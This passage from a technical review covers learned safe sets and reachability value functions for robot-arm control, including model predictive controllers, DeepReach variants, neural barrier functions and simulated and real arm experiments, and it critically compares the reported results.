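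This can go wrong with a horizon of three steps. Suppose that from a state A in S, the robot can return to S only after exactly three steps. From another state B in S, it can return after one step but cannot be in S after two or three. Both states meet the old condition. The controller plans to pass through A, but one step before arriving it switches to B because its objective favors B. At B, the hard constraint no longer applies, and no three-step plan from there ends in S. If the controller had kept to A, there would have been a three-step plan ending in S.

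### Trying every position at once

Parallel-constraint MPC solves N problems, each requiring a different one of the N planned states to be in S. Of the solutions it finds, it uses the one whose constrained state is furthest ahead. It would handle state B, because one of the problems requires only the next state to be in S.

Its recursive feasibility rests on a weaker condition. For some k below N, the robot must be able to reach S in more than k steps, and at most N, from every state where it can reach S in exactly k. The guaranteed entry into S comes at most one step closer with each control step. When it is k steps away, the condition ensures that there is a plan that enters S later, which extends the guarantee again. Because the robot can change course before it enters S, it doesn't have to be able to continue from the state it was heading for.

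Lunardi and colleagues also consider the ordinary hard terminal constraint. When the problem has no solution, their controller follows the rest of its last plan and keeps trying to find a new one. They prove that this is safe if, for some k below N, every state that can reach S in k steps can also reach it in exactly N. The drawback is that the controller may follow an old plan for up to N steps without adjusting it.

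The full version of the parallel method needs N processors. Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, tested it and versions with 4, 8 and 16 processor cores on a simulated three-joint arm, with 500 runs per controller. With safety margins of 2, 10 and 15 per cent, the full version completed 4, 8.2 and 11.6 per cent more tasks than receding-constraint MPC. It also reached the target sooner, in 225 steps on average instead of 262. It was not clearly safer, because it failed 1.8 and 1.4 per cent more often at the two smaller margins and 0.6 per cent less often at the largest. Four cores were enough to outperform the receding constraint if they covered the last steps of the horizon or were spread evenly along it. Assigning them to the steps that had previously come closest to satisfying the constraint gave the worst results.

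### Stopping when no plan is left

None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly for a learned set, so all three controllers have a safe-abort manoeuvre. When the robot nears the last guaranteed state in S, the controller starts to compute a trajectory from that state to rest. Meanwhile, it keeps looking for a new plan that satisfies the safe-set constraint further ahead. If it has found none by the time the robot reaches that state, the robot follows the stopping trajectory. Once at rest, the robot can try the task again.

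Lunardi and colleagues prove that a controller with this manoeuvre never violates a constraint, under three assumptions:

- From every state in S, the robot can come to rest within M steps without violating a limit.
- The controller has the processors to compute the stopping trajectory alongside the plans.
- It finishes this computation before the robot reaches the state from which the trajectory starts.

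The set no longer has to be invariant in any sense, but it must not contain a single false-safe state.

Earlier versions met neither the first nor the third assumption. In the 2023 tests, the stopping computation took up to 80 milliseconds with the receding constraint, while one control step lasted 5 milliseconds. The 2025 paper assumed that the computation would fit into one step. Even with that assumption, the manoeuvre often failed because the learned set contained states from which the arm could not stop. Fontanari and colleagues report that, with a 2 per cent margin, it failed 91 per cent of the time with the parallel method and 65 per cent with the receding constraint. They attribute the difference to the parallel controller starting the manoeuvre closer to the first joint's limit. With a 15 per cent margin, the manoeuvre still failed 37 per cent of the time with the parallel method.

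The 2026 paper shortens the computation by using a smaller set, which includes only states from which the arm can stop within 45 steps, or 0.225 seconds in the main tests. For the single joint at 0.4 rad, such a limit would reduce the highest permitted speed from 2 to about 1.1 rad/s. The controller also runs only one iteration of Newton's method to find the stopping trajectory, rather than iterating until it converges. In the simulations, this produced as many successful stops as full convergence. The computation took 1.71 milliseconds on average and less than 5 milliseconds in 99.76 per cent of 423 cases. This approach removes the need for a second processor, except in the parallel method.

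### Four joints of the Z1 in simulation

In the main test, the Z1 had to move its hand to a target near a ball and the floor. Lunardi and colleagues moved four joints and held the other two still, which left eight state variables. Each controller ran for four simulated seconds from each of the same 400 random starting positions. A run failed if a joint exceeded its limits or the hand hit an obstacle. The team did not limit the hand's speed because they wanted to see whether their methods could make an unsafe controller safe.

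With a horizon of 15 steps (75 milliseconds), the controller without a terminal set failed in almost 70 per cent of runs. The controller whose plans all end at rest never failed at any horizon. The controllers with a learned set were much less sensitive to the horizon than the one without a terminal set. At horizons of up to 30 steps, the three with safe abort failed less often than the one with only a soft terminal constraint.

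Lunardi and colleagues then fixed the horizon at 45 steps and varied the margin by which they reduced the network's speed limits. Larger margins made all three safe-abort controllers safer. The receding and parallel methods failed least, and with margins above 30 per cent the receding method failed in fewer than 2 per cent of the 400 runs.

To measure performance, they computed the best possible trajectory for the whole four seconds and compared each controller's total cost with that trajectory's cost. With a learned set, the cost was about 15 per cent above the optimum at small margins and 18 per cent at large ones. The controller that plans to end at rest was always more than 30 per cent above the optimum, and shorter horizons increased its cost much further. The averages include only tasks in which no controller failed, so they leave out many of the hardest cases.

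The learned set therefore roughly halved the excess cost but led to a small number of failures. Based on these simulations, the controller that always plans to stop is the better choice if any collision is unacceptable. The learned set is more attractive where the computer can plan only a short way ahead or where slow motion is a serious drawback.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from moving the constraint. The three new controllers check each plan and can abort, while the baselines do neither. The 2023 tests on the three-joint arm separate these effects, although they had only 100 runs per controller:

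| Controller | Failures, 2 per cent margin | Failures, 10 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Soft terminal constraint | 31 | 31 |
| Soft terminal constraint with abort | 19 | 8 |
| Hard terminal constraint with abort | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint with abort | 5 | 3 |

The abort manoeuvre accounts for most of the reduction with the larger margin, but it is less reliable with the smaller one, where the receding constraint matters more.

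The controller must finish its computations within a control step of 5 milliseconds. For the receding constraint, 99 per cent of the MPC computations on the Z1 took less than 4.78 milliseconds. Lunardi and colleagues give no computing time for the parallel method because the software solved its problems one after another. They expect each problem to take about as long as one with a hard terminal constraint, for which the corresponding figure was 4.15 milliseconds.

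### When the model of the arm is wrong

The proofs assume that the arm moves exactly as predicted. Lunardi and colleagues ran a second set of simulations to test what happens when it does not. The Z1 now moved five joints and had to reach a target without any part of the arm touching the floor or a window-shaped frame. In each run, they changed the links' inertial properties at random, while the controller kept using the original values. They ran 100 simulations from the same starting position for each level of error.

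To leave room for the errors, they widened the simulated joint ranges by 0.4 per cent at each end and moved the obstacle surfaces back by 1.5 millimetres. Tightening the controller's own limits would have been more realistic but would have required a new network for each margin.

Failures increased with the size of the error for all controllers except the one that plans to stop, which was again very safe and slow. The controller without a terminal set did worst. With errors of up to 10 per cent and small margins, the receding and parallel methods had about 10 per cent fewer failures than the controller without a terminal set and those with a terminal constraint. Lunardi and colleagues chose the margins by hand to illustrate the trend and do not present the test as a full account of model uncertainty. For example, the test left out friction, which later proved important on the real arm.

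### Which assumptions the tests support

An optimiser can check the conditions on S one state at a time by searching for a suitable trajectory. Lunardi and colleagues did this for 100,000 states near the boundary of each learned set, where violations are most likely. In the table, Bⱼ(S) is the set of states from which the arm can reach S in exactly j steps without breaking a limit, and the percentages are the shares of states for which the optimiser found no suitable trajectory.

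| Condition | Sufficient for | Four joints | Five joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| S ⊆ B₁(S), classic control invariance | hard terminal constraint | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| S ⊆ B_K(S) for one K ≤ N | receding constraint | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| S ⊆ B₁(S) ∪ … ∪ B_N(S) | parallel constraint | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| B_k(S) ⊆ B_N(S) for one k < N | hard terminal constraint that falls back on its last plan | 0.031% | 0.079% |
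| B_k(S) ⊆ B_{k+1}(S) ∪ … ∪ B_N(S) for one k < N | parallel constraint | 0.02% | 0.071% |

As a rough illustration of these rates, if an arm spent 100 control steps near the boundary and each state were an independent draw, it would have a 60 per cent chance of meeting at least one state that violates classic invariance. It would have a 2 per cent chance of meeting at least one that violates the weakest condition.

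Lunardi and colleagues think these numbers explain their controllers' better results. The numbers fit the results for the parallel method, but not for the receding constraint, whose condition fails almost as often as classic invariance. The hard terminal constraint's condition fails far less often, yet that method led to more failures in the simulations. The abort manoeuvre probably complicates the comparison, since its success depends on false-safe states and not on invariance.

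The theorems require each condition to hold at every state, and even the weakest condition failed at about 20 of the sampled states in the four-joint set. Some of these failures may come from the optimiser, which can miss a trajectory that exists. But even a sample with no violations would not prove that the condition holds at every state. A later section covers the statistical guarantees that samples can support.

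It is also unproven that the learned sets contain no false-safe states, and the remaining failures at small margins suggest that they do contain some. The proofs also assume that the solver finds a valid plan whenever one exists. In practice, the solver runs only one Newton iteration per control step, and the resulting plan may not satisfy all the constraints. The controller then checks the plan against the joint limits and obstacles, but not against the safe-set constraint, because requiring plans to pass that check caused many unnecessary aborts. In one recorded run, the state that a hard constraint was supposed to keep inside the learned set was slightly outside it several times.

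### Five joints learned, six joints moving

The five-joint set took 1.2 million training points and about 72 hours of computing, while the four-joint set took 600,000 points and about 10 hours, so each point took 3.6 times as long with five joints. The more complicated obstacles and the collision checks for the whole arm may explain part of this increase.

The five-joint run also covers its larger space less densely, even with twice as many points. The network's input has one dimension fewer than the state, so it has seven dimensions for four joints and nine for five. On a regular grid, 600,000 points would give 6.7 values per dimension for four joints, and 1.2 million would give 4.7 for five. Keeping 6.7 values would take about 27 million points for five joints and 1.2 billion for six. At the speed of the five-joint run, that would take over two months for five joints and about eight years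 for six. A network does not necessarily need the same density everywhere, so these figures only indicate how quickly the computation grows.

For the experiment on the real Z1, Lunardi and colleagues planned the motion of all six joints but reused the five-joint network instead of learning a six-joint set. Wherever the plan had to be in the safe set, they required the sixth joint to be at rest at the angle it had during training. The joint could move at other points in the plan. This keeps the learning problem small, but it excludes safe states in which the sixth joint is moving or at another angle.

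The arm followed a box in a person's hand while keeping 15 centimetres away from it along one axis. A motion-capture system supplied the box's position ten times a second, and the person deliberately led the arm towards the obstacles. In the recorded run, the arm stayed within its joint limits and did not hit anything. The solver took less than 8.29 milliseconds in 99 per cent of the steps, within the 10 milliseconds available. The complete cycle, which ran in Python, finished within 10 milliseconds in only 92 per cent of the steps.

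Because friction in the joints was high, the controller planned each step from the state predicted by its previous plan rather than the arm's measured state, and sent the result to the Z1's built-in position controller as a reference. The run shows that receding-constraint MPC can produce safe references for six joints at nearly the required speed. Without the measured state, the planner could not detect when the arm departed from its plan, so the run did not test whether the method can recover from such departures.

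## Learning the value function from its own equation

VBOC trains its network on solved optimal control problems, and the number of problems required grows too fast for the method to handle six joints. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, needs no solved examples. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation relates the value V at each state to its rates of change there, so one can check at any state and time how far a network that approximates V violates the equation. DeepReach trains the network to reduce that error.

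### Training on the violation

The network takes a state x and a time t and returns a number V_θ(x, t), where θ stands for its adjustable weights. With three hidden layers of 512 units each, it stores fewer than a million weights in under 4 MB. A grid with 51 points per axis for the three-joint arm takes up 70 GB.

Software can differentiate a network exactly with respect to its inputs, which gives ∂V_θ/∂t and ∇V_θ at a single point without any neighbouring grid points. The loss, averaged over random samples, is

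|V_θ(x, T) − ℓ(x)| + λ |min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ), ℓ(x) − V_θ(x, t) }|.

The first term applies only at the end of the horizon, T, where V must equal the margin ℓ. The second term, weighted by λ, measures how much V violates the variational inequality from the first section.

For the single joint, which brakes at up to 5 rad/s², the network might learn V_θ = r − v²/12, as if the joint could brake at 6 rad/s². At 0.4 rad from the stop and 2.1 rad/s, V_θ is +0.03 and the true value is −0.04, so the state is false-safe. Under full braking, V_θ would fall at 0.35 rad/s, whereas the true value would stay constant. The violation is therefore −0.35, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its magnitude.

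The terminal term is essential because the equation has useless solutions. For example, a constant that never exceeds ℓ has zero gradient and zero rate of change, so it satisfies the second term exactly.

Training runs backwards in time, like a grid solver:

1. For 10,000 iterations, the network learns only to reproduce ℓ at time T.
2. The second term is then switched on, for times just before T.
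3. Over the next 100,000 iterations, the range of times extends steadily back to the start of the horizon. Each iteration uses 65,000 random states.

The order of training matters because the value at one moment depends on the values after it. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, reports that learning the whole horizon at once lets errors at short horizons compound at longer horizons.

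Each sample also requires finding the best control and the worst disturbance. For an arm's torques, the signs of a few numbers determine the best choice. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes that existing neural methods typically assume a closed-form solution like this one. There is generally no closed-form solution for the worst-case value of an unknown payload, because its mass affects the accelerations through the inverse of the mass matrix.

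### Why sine waves

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where pieces meet. The true gradient of the joint's value function along the velocity axis is −v/5, which changes smoothly. A poor gradient makes the loss inaccurate, and a gradient with the wrong sign makes the controller run a motor at full torque in the wrong direction.

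Bansal and Tomlin use sines instead. The derivative of a sine is another sine, shifted by a quarter of a wave, so the network can represent the gradient about as well as the function. In their three-dimensional test, ReLU and two smooth alternatives, tanh and the sigmoid, gave mean squared errors about ten times as large as those from sines. However, Wang and Wu (2023) point out in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* that sines make the network harder to optimise.

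### Three, six, nine and ten dimensions

The first tests involved vehicles. In the basic game, a pursuer has one second to come within 0.25 metres of an evader. Both move at 0.75 m/s and can turn at up to 3 rad/s.

| Problem | State variables | Training time | Result | Independent ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer and evader, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | 0.43% volume error | Nearly analytic solution and a grid |
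| Pursuer and evader, separate coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | Mean squared error 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Same solution, in relative coordinates |
| Two evaders and a pursuer | 9 | 20 hours | Plausible simulated trajectories | None |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 25 hours | Plausible simulated trajectories | None |

The training times are out of date, since Wang and Wu trained similar networks in about two hours in 2023. Weekly and Bayen's timings show that a grid solver is much faster still in three dimensions.

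Going from three variables to six barely changed the error or the training time. But the six-dimensional problem is the same game in separate coordinates, so V still depends on only three relative coordinates, as in the chase that Rúbies Royo and Tomlin used. Bansal and Tomlin say that the complexity is the same in both cases. A three-joint arm has no such redundancy in general, because the effects of gravity, joint limits and obstacles depend on the shoulder's absolute angle. The test shows that DeepReach can handle redundant variables, which a grid cannot, but it does not show that a six-dimensional arm is equally easy.

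The nine-dimensional game reduces to six relative coordinates in the same way. It was meant to find states in which the pursuer can drive the two evaders into each other, a danger that analysing the vehicles in pairs misses. The simulations showed such collisions, as well as narrow escapes from starting positions just outside the learned unsafe set. But all three vehicles followed the learned value function, so the evaders may have collided because they steered badly, or escaped because the pursuer did.

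Wang and Wu checked their own networks for the nine-dimensional game more systematically, by simulating 100,000 random starting states. The outcomes contradicted the network's prediction in 19 per cent of cases for a network like the original, with sines in every layer, and in 23.5 per cent for one with ReLU in every layer. These figures count errors in both directions and depend on the learned controls of all the vehicles, so they are not rates of false-safe states, but they are far above the 0.43 per cent volume error in three dimensions.

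Bansal and Tomlin did not expect DeepReach "to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general", because they regarded the curse as a fundamental limit of methods based on dynamic programming. They suspected that the value functions of many common robots have some low-dimensional structure, which would explain their results in nine and ten dimensions.

### Fixing the end and adding examples

The original loss has to balance two terms, and an error at the end of the horizon spreads to all earlier times. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, remove the first term by using the form from Rúbies Royo and Tomlin's 2016 method, which is exact at time T:

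V_θ(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) O_θ(x, t),

where O_θ is the network's output.

Singh and colleagues had a numerical ground truth for a bicycle robot and a two-dimensional rolling wheel, but not for every case. To compare versions without one, they measured how much of the state space they could certify as safe, or as able to reach a goal. They used a statistical correction from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which a later section explains. This correction counts a state as safe only if V_θ exceeds a threshold that allows for the network's errors. At a 99.99 per cent safety level, the exact end condition raised the certified share from 0.4 to 33.4 per cent for a landing rocket, from 41.4 to 61.1 per cent for the bicycle robot and from 62.3 to 68.6 per cent for several aircraft.

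The violation alone can still be a weak guide. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, therefore again add examples, using approximate ones that take little computation. From a random state, their program simulates 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, and repeats this ten times. The best margin becomes a label for V. Since V is the margin under the best possible control, a label from any particular control sequence cannot be too high, apart from simulation errors. States along the same trajectory provide more labels.

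The network first learns from these labels, then from labels and violations together, moving backwards in time. After every 0.2 seconds of horizon, the program computes new labels, using the value learned so far to evaluate the state where each trajectory ends. A final phase gives extra weight to states that the network classifies as safe but that are unsafe in simulation.

The effect of labels can be measured on a drone that moves only up and down, between a floor and a ceiling. It has two state variables and one fixed parameter, so the true answer can be computed on a grid. Trained on the equation alone, the network learned a far too optimistic safe set, with a mean squared error of 7.81. Adding labels from 300 starting states, which took about a second to generate, reduced the error to 0.009. A network trained on ten million labels without the equation had an error of 0.41.

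In the thirteen-dimensional test, a quadrotor must avoid a vertical pillar for one second. Its state consists of three position coordinates, three velocities, three rotation rates and a quaternion, which describes orientation with four numbers. With labels, the certified share of the state space rose from 71.3 to 93.7 per cent at a 99.9 per cent safety level. There is no ground truth for comparison, but the true safe share is at most 96.9 per cent, because the quadrotor is already touching the pillar in 3.1 per cent of the states.

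This problem, too, has fewer effective dimensions than variables. The pillar is infinitely tall, so height and vertical speed do not matter. Rotating the whole scene about the pillar does not change the problem, and three numbers are enough to specify an orientation. That leaves nine quantities, still far too many for any grid.

The forty-dimensional benchmark has one "publisher" variable that influences 39 "subscribers", each with its own control. The task is to reach a target. The true answer is known because the system splits into 39 two-variable problems. Labels reduced the mean squared error from 11.27 to 0.0062. The benchmark shows that training can handle many inputs, but it has none of the coupling that makes an arm difficult.

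The 2025 method does not handle disturbances. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) mentions a later adversarial version that does.

### Trying the controls instead of differentiating

Sine networks have trouble where V has kinks, and may produce ripples there. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the gradient. For each motor, the method simulates one short step at each of the two torque limits, with the other motors held at a middle setting, and compares the values of the two resulting states. For the joint at 0.4 rad and 2 rad/s, a tenth of a second of full braking leads to a state with V = 0, and full acceleration leads to one with V = −0.45, so braking is better. The method chooses the disturbance in the same way, except that it prefers the lower value.

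A second network learns to imitate these choices. The value network learns to return the smaller of ℓ(x) and the value one step later. This resembles the 2016 method that failed on the three-joint arm, where each round of training carried over the errors of the previous one. To limit this accumulation of errors, the method divides the horizon into windows, each with its own networks. Before freezing a window's networks, it also simulates the learned controls to the end of that window and corrects the values to match. In a ten-dimensional driving task, replacing the windows with a single network reduced the success rate from 99.7 to 9.3 per cent, and omitting the correction reduced it to 65.6 per cent.

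The table compares the three versions. A dash means that the papers give no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Measure | Exact end condition only | With MPC labels | Gradient-free | Independent ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a parameter | Mean squared error | 7.81 | 0.009 | – | Grid |
| Quadrotor and pillar | 13 | Certified share | 71.3% | 93.7% | – | None |
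| Publisher-subscriber, 2025 | 40 | Mean squared error | 11.27 | 0.0062 | – | By splitting |
| Publisher-subscriber, 2026 | 40 | Mean squared error | – | 0.007 | 0.006 | By splitting |
| Publisher-subscriber, 2026 | 80 | Mean squared error | – | 0.026 | 0.023 | By splitting |
| Two cars, narrow passage | 10 | Successful runs | – | 2.5% | 99.7% | None |
| Quadrotor and gate | 13 | Certified share | – | 0% | 3.65% | None |

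In 40 and 80 dimensions, the gradient-free method performs about as well as the MPC-guided one. It does better on problems with long horizons and sharp-edged failure sets. In the driving task, two cars have eight seconds to pass a stranded car, starting from states that are safe by construction.

In the gate test, a quadrotor has to fly through a one-metre-square opening while staying within strict speed limits. The learned set, certified at a 99 per cent safety level, covers only 3.7 per cent of random starting states. The share is small because no control can keep the quadrotor safe from most of those states. The learned controls succeeded from 4.8 per cent of all the starting states. Each success shows that its starting state was safe, at least in the simulation, so the true safe share is probably at least that large. The learned set therefore misses a good part of the safe states.

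Feng and colleagues (2026) also test games with a real opponent. In a four-dimensional game where a robot avoids a person who can turn faster, 206 of 20,000 simulated runs failed from states that the network had classified as safe, compared with 1,569 for a solution from the grid library OptimizedDP. They attribute the grid's errors to numerical artefacts from sharp changes in V. The simulations used each method's own controls, so the test compares value and controller together.

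The method assumes that the best control is always at a limit. In discrete time this is only approximately true, and the approximation improves as the steps get shorter. But with very short steps, the two trial states become so similar that errors in the network can determine which one is chosen. On a two-link arm, the learned controls were close to a numerical solution except with steps of half a second.

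### What the convergence theorem proves

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves two results about a variant of DeepReach whose loss is the largest violation anywhere instead of the average. The first is that networks with arbitrarily small loss exist. The second is that if training produces a sequence of networks whose loss tends to zero, their largest error over any bounded region also tends to zero.

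The proof assumes that V has a gradient everywhere and that this gradient changes gradually, which rules out kinks. Even a single joint with a stop at each end breaks this assumption, because its margin is the distance to the nearer stop and has a kink halfway between the stops. Hofgard considers the assumption unproblematic for the two-vehicle game, although Bansal and Tomlin describe the surface of that game's unsafe set as non-differentiable in places.

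The theorem also gives no rate, so it does not bound the error for a given loss. However, a bound on the worst violation limits how far V_θ can overestimate V. If the violation is at most ε at every state and time, V_θ is exact at time T, and time is in seconds, then the function V_θ − ε(1 + T − t) never exceeds ℓ, and some control keeps it from falling whatever the disturbance does. Under that control, the margin never drops below this function's starting value. So V_θ overestimates V by at most ε(1 + T − t), which is 2ε at the start of a one-second horizon.

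However, the error measured in training is an average over random samples, and it can be small even when the learned function is useless. Suppose the joint has between 0 and 1 rad left, its velocity can reach 10 rad/s in either direction, and the horizon is one second. A function that stays at zero until the last hundredth of a second, then rises to r at the end, has the right terminal values and satisfies the equation exactly for 99 per cent of the horizon. Its average violation is only about 0.003, yet at the start it classifies every state as unsafe. Its worst violation is about 10, so checking the maximum would reveal the problem.

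Training backwards in time makes this shortcut harder to find, because the network must learn the last moments correctly first. In the 2025 tests by Feng and colleagues, leaving out the backward schedule reduced the certified share for the quadrotor and pillar from 93.7 per cent to zero. They also warn that a network can be far from the true value function even when its training loss is low, as happened with the vertical drone.

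Small pockets of error are harder to exclude. A box that spans a tenth of the range of every variable fills a millionth of a six-dimensional state space, so it has almost no influence on the average. In twelve dimensions it fills a trillionth. DeepReach draws 6.5 billion states in total over 100,000 iterations, and the chance that any of them falls into a given box of this size is less than 1 per cent.

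Hofgard tried the worst-case loss on the three-dimensional game, where the true answer is known. After 16 hours of ordinary training, about five minutes of further training on the largest sampled violation noticeably reduced the maximum error. Because this loss still relies on samples, it can also miss a small region where the violation is large.

The usual loss discards useful information by ignoring the sign of the violation. In the joint example, the violation is negative for the optimistic function with a braking rate of 6 rad/s² and positive for a pessimistic one with a rate of 4 rad/s². *ConDR* (2026) points out that DeepReach penalises both equally, which allows it to classify unsafe states as safe, and proposes learning a subsolution instead. If the violation is nowhere negative and V_θ does not exceed ℓ at the end, the argument above with ε = 0 shows that V_θ never exceeds V. The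 difficulty is again establishing these conditions at every state, not just the sampled ones.

### Neural control barrier functions

A safety filter can work with less than the exact value function. A control barrier function h is positive inside its safe set, zero on the boundary, and satisfies

max over u of ∇h · f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as γh. This decrease condition limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. On the boundary itself, some control must keep h from falling, so the robot can stay in the set. For an arm, finding the permitted control closest to the nominal command is a small quadratic program.

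With h = V and α(h) = γh, the condition becomes the first section's requirement that V fall no faster than γV. No valid barrier function that respects the constraints has a larger safe set than V, but many have smaller ones. For the joint moving towards its stop, h = r − v²/(2b) is valid for any b up to the true braking rate of 5 rad/s². With b = 2.5, it allows 1.41 rad/s at 0.4 rad from the stop, where the true limit is 2 rad/s. With b = 6, no control can keep h from falling at the boundary, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

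A neural control barrier function is a network trained to satisfy such a condition at sampled states. Any function that meets the condition is valid, so finding one is easier than finding V, but the resulting safe set may be much too small. In 2025, Feng and colleagues trained a barrier function for the quadrotor and pillar to compare with their own method. Its safe set covered 51.7 per cent of the state space after six hours of training, while their method's certified set covered 93.7 per cent after three. They could not apply their statistical correction to the barrier function, so its 51.7 per cent may include states wrongly classified as safe.

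*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) combines the two approaches by learning the converged V and using it as the barrier function. Without a time variable, no terminal condition rules out constant solutions, so the method adds labels, which it computes by searching over control sequences. Since the best control is almost always at a limit, the search considers only extreme controls. Three motors and 20 steps still give about 10¹⁸ sequences, so it has to discard most branches early. Discarding a good branch makes a label too low, which is the safe direction, but too short a horizon makes it too high because the search misses failures just beyond the horizon.

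Derajić and colleagues tested the method on 15 systems and report large, reliable safe sets where the alternatives were overcautious or failed. A mobile robot also used one of the networks to avoid pedestrians. Because no formal bound on the error exists, they check each network after training by running simulations from random states, half inside its safe set and half outside.

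## Larger arms: twelve state variables, two arms and camera images

Most tests of DeepReach and its successors involved vehicles. Since 2025, three groups have used learned value functions to control larger arms. One group's function covers all twelve state variables of a six-joint arm, another's covers the joint angles of two arms, and the third's takes camera images as input. None of the groups had a correct solution to the full arm problem for comparison, so the main evidence is how often the arms failed in test runs.

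### A six-joint Kuka arm carrying coffee

Lunardi and colleagues learned safe sets for at most five joints of the Z1. In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) learned a value function for six joints of a simulated Kuka iiwa, a seven-joint arm whose wrist joint they locked. The state consists of six angles and six velocities, and the controls are the six motor torques. The arm has to carry a cup of coffee quickly past an obstacle.

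The failure set is a cylinder that the hand must not enter, though other parts of the arm may pass through it. The model leaves out the coffee and instead sets fixed limits on each joint's acceleration so that the arm does not move too abruptly. These limits do not rule out a spill. If a joint turns steadily at 2 rad/s, its own acceleration is zero, but a cup 0.8 metres from its axis accelerates inwards at 3.2 m/s², which tilts the surface of the coffee by 18 degrees.

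The controller is an MPC that plans 15 steps of 0.01 seconds and requires V ≥ 0 at the last planned state. The baseline is the same controller without this condition. It still keeps every planned state out of the cylinder, but its plan covers only 0.15 seconds and can end just before an unavoidable failure.

Wang and colleagues ran both controllers from 15 starting states, with one second for the task. The controller with the value function succeeded 11 times and the baseline 3 times. In the run that they plotted, the baseline headed straight for the goal until it could no longer avoid the cylinder, while the other controller moved away from the obstacle first. The difference in success is unlikely to be due to chance, but 15 runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 successes out of 15 is about 45 to 92 per cent.

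Wang and colleagues prove that their controller is recursively feasible when the value function is exact and there is no disturbance, so under those conditions the hand should never enter the cylinder if it starts from a safe state. They also tested the controller on a car with four state variables, whose value function they computed on a grid. The car succeeded in at least 99 per cent of runs with planning horizons of 10, 20 and 40 steps, while the baseline succeeded in 80, 90 and 98 per cent. Errors in the learned value function may therefore have caused some of the arm's four failures, although some of those runs may have started from states where no control could have kept the arm safe.

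The acceleration limits may also have contributed. They are constraints in the MPC problem, but the failure set that defines V contains only the cylinder. If the training of V allowed harder braking than the MPC does, V would be too optimistic even without any learning error. Suppose the single joint can brake at 5 rad/s² but the MPC permits only 3 rad/s². At 0.4 rad from the stop, V would allow 2 rad/s, but the joint can stop in time under the MPC's limit only if it is moving at 1.55 rad/s or less.

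### Two to five arms in one workspace

Arms that share a workspace must also avoid each other. *NeHMO* (Chen and Qureshi, 2025) presents a value function learned for two six-joint UR5 arms, and a revised version (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026) extends the tests to five arms.

This value function also has twelve state variables, but they are the six joint angles of each arm. The model has no masses or torques. The controller sets the joint velocities directly, and each can change instantly to any value within its limit. A joint in this model can therefore always stop before it hits its mechanical stop, however fast it is moving. A real joint that brakes at 5 rad/s² from 2 rad/s turns another 0.4 rad after the command to stop. A model with torques would also need the joint velocities as state variables, which would bring the total for both arms to 24.

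The other arm makes the problem hard. The Hamilton-Jacobi game treats one arm as the control and the other as the disturbance, whose motion is chosen to cause a collision. The margin ℓ is the distance between the two arms, which Chen and Qureshi approximate with a separate neural network because the exact distance is hard to compute. Each arm's controller has the other arm's exact joint angles but not its intended motion.

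For two discs with the same top speed in open space, V equals the current gap, because one can retreat as fast as the other approaches. An arm cannot retreat like this because its base is fixed. If the other arm can reach the base, a collision is unavoidable over a long enough horizon, so the analysis is useful only over a short one. The planner chooses constant joint velocities for the next 0.1 seconds and assumes that the other arm will make the most dangerous move in that time. At the end of the interval, the value for a further 0.3 seconds must exceed a margin of 0.05. If the optimiser finds no solution in time, the arm uses the safest control according to V.

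With more than two arms, the planner applies this condition to each of the other arms, using the same two-arm network. This avoids training a larger network, but it allows the leaking-corner error, because the motion that avoids one arm may hit another.

Chen and Qureshi train the network with DeepReach's loss, but the network learns only the difference between V and ℓ, and they use a mirror symmetry of the two arms to halve the training data. They could check the result for two planar arms with two joints each, because a grid solution exists for that case. The average error was about 0.010, compared with 0.016 for the original DeepReach. The paper's 2026 version gives almost the same errors but lists 80 million training samples for DeepReach instead of 8 billion, so one of these figures is probably a mistake.

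The main test used 100 random pairs of starting and goal positions for two simulated UR5 arms with their bases 0.6 metres apart. The baselines included CHOMP, which plans the full motion of both arms together, and a planner that Ha and colleagues trained by trial and error. A naive planner moved each arm towards its goal and ignored the other. The table gives percentages of runs, and the last column covers runs without a collision in which at least one arm did not reach its goal.

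| Arms | Planner | All reached goals | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two UR5 | NeHMO | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| Two UR5 | Same planner, original DeepReach value | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Two UR5 | Ha and colleagues | 79 | 13 | 8 |
| Two UR5 | CHOMP | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Two UR5 | Naive | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Three UR5 | NeHMO | 86 | 5 | 9 |
| Three UR5 | CHOMP | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Five UR5 | NeHMO | 66 | 8 | 26 |
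| Five UR5 | CHOMP | 32 | 68 | 0 |
| UR5 and Kinova | NeHMO on both | 79 | 6 | 15 |
| UR5 and Kinova | NeHMO on the UR5, naive on the Kinova | 47 | 39 | 14 |
| UR5 and Kinova | Naive on both | 0 | 100 | 0 |

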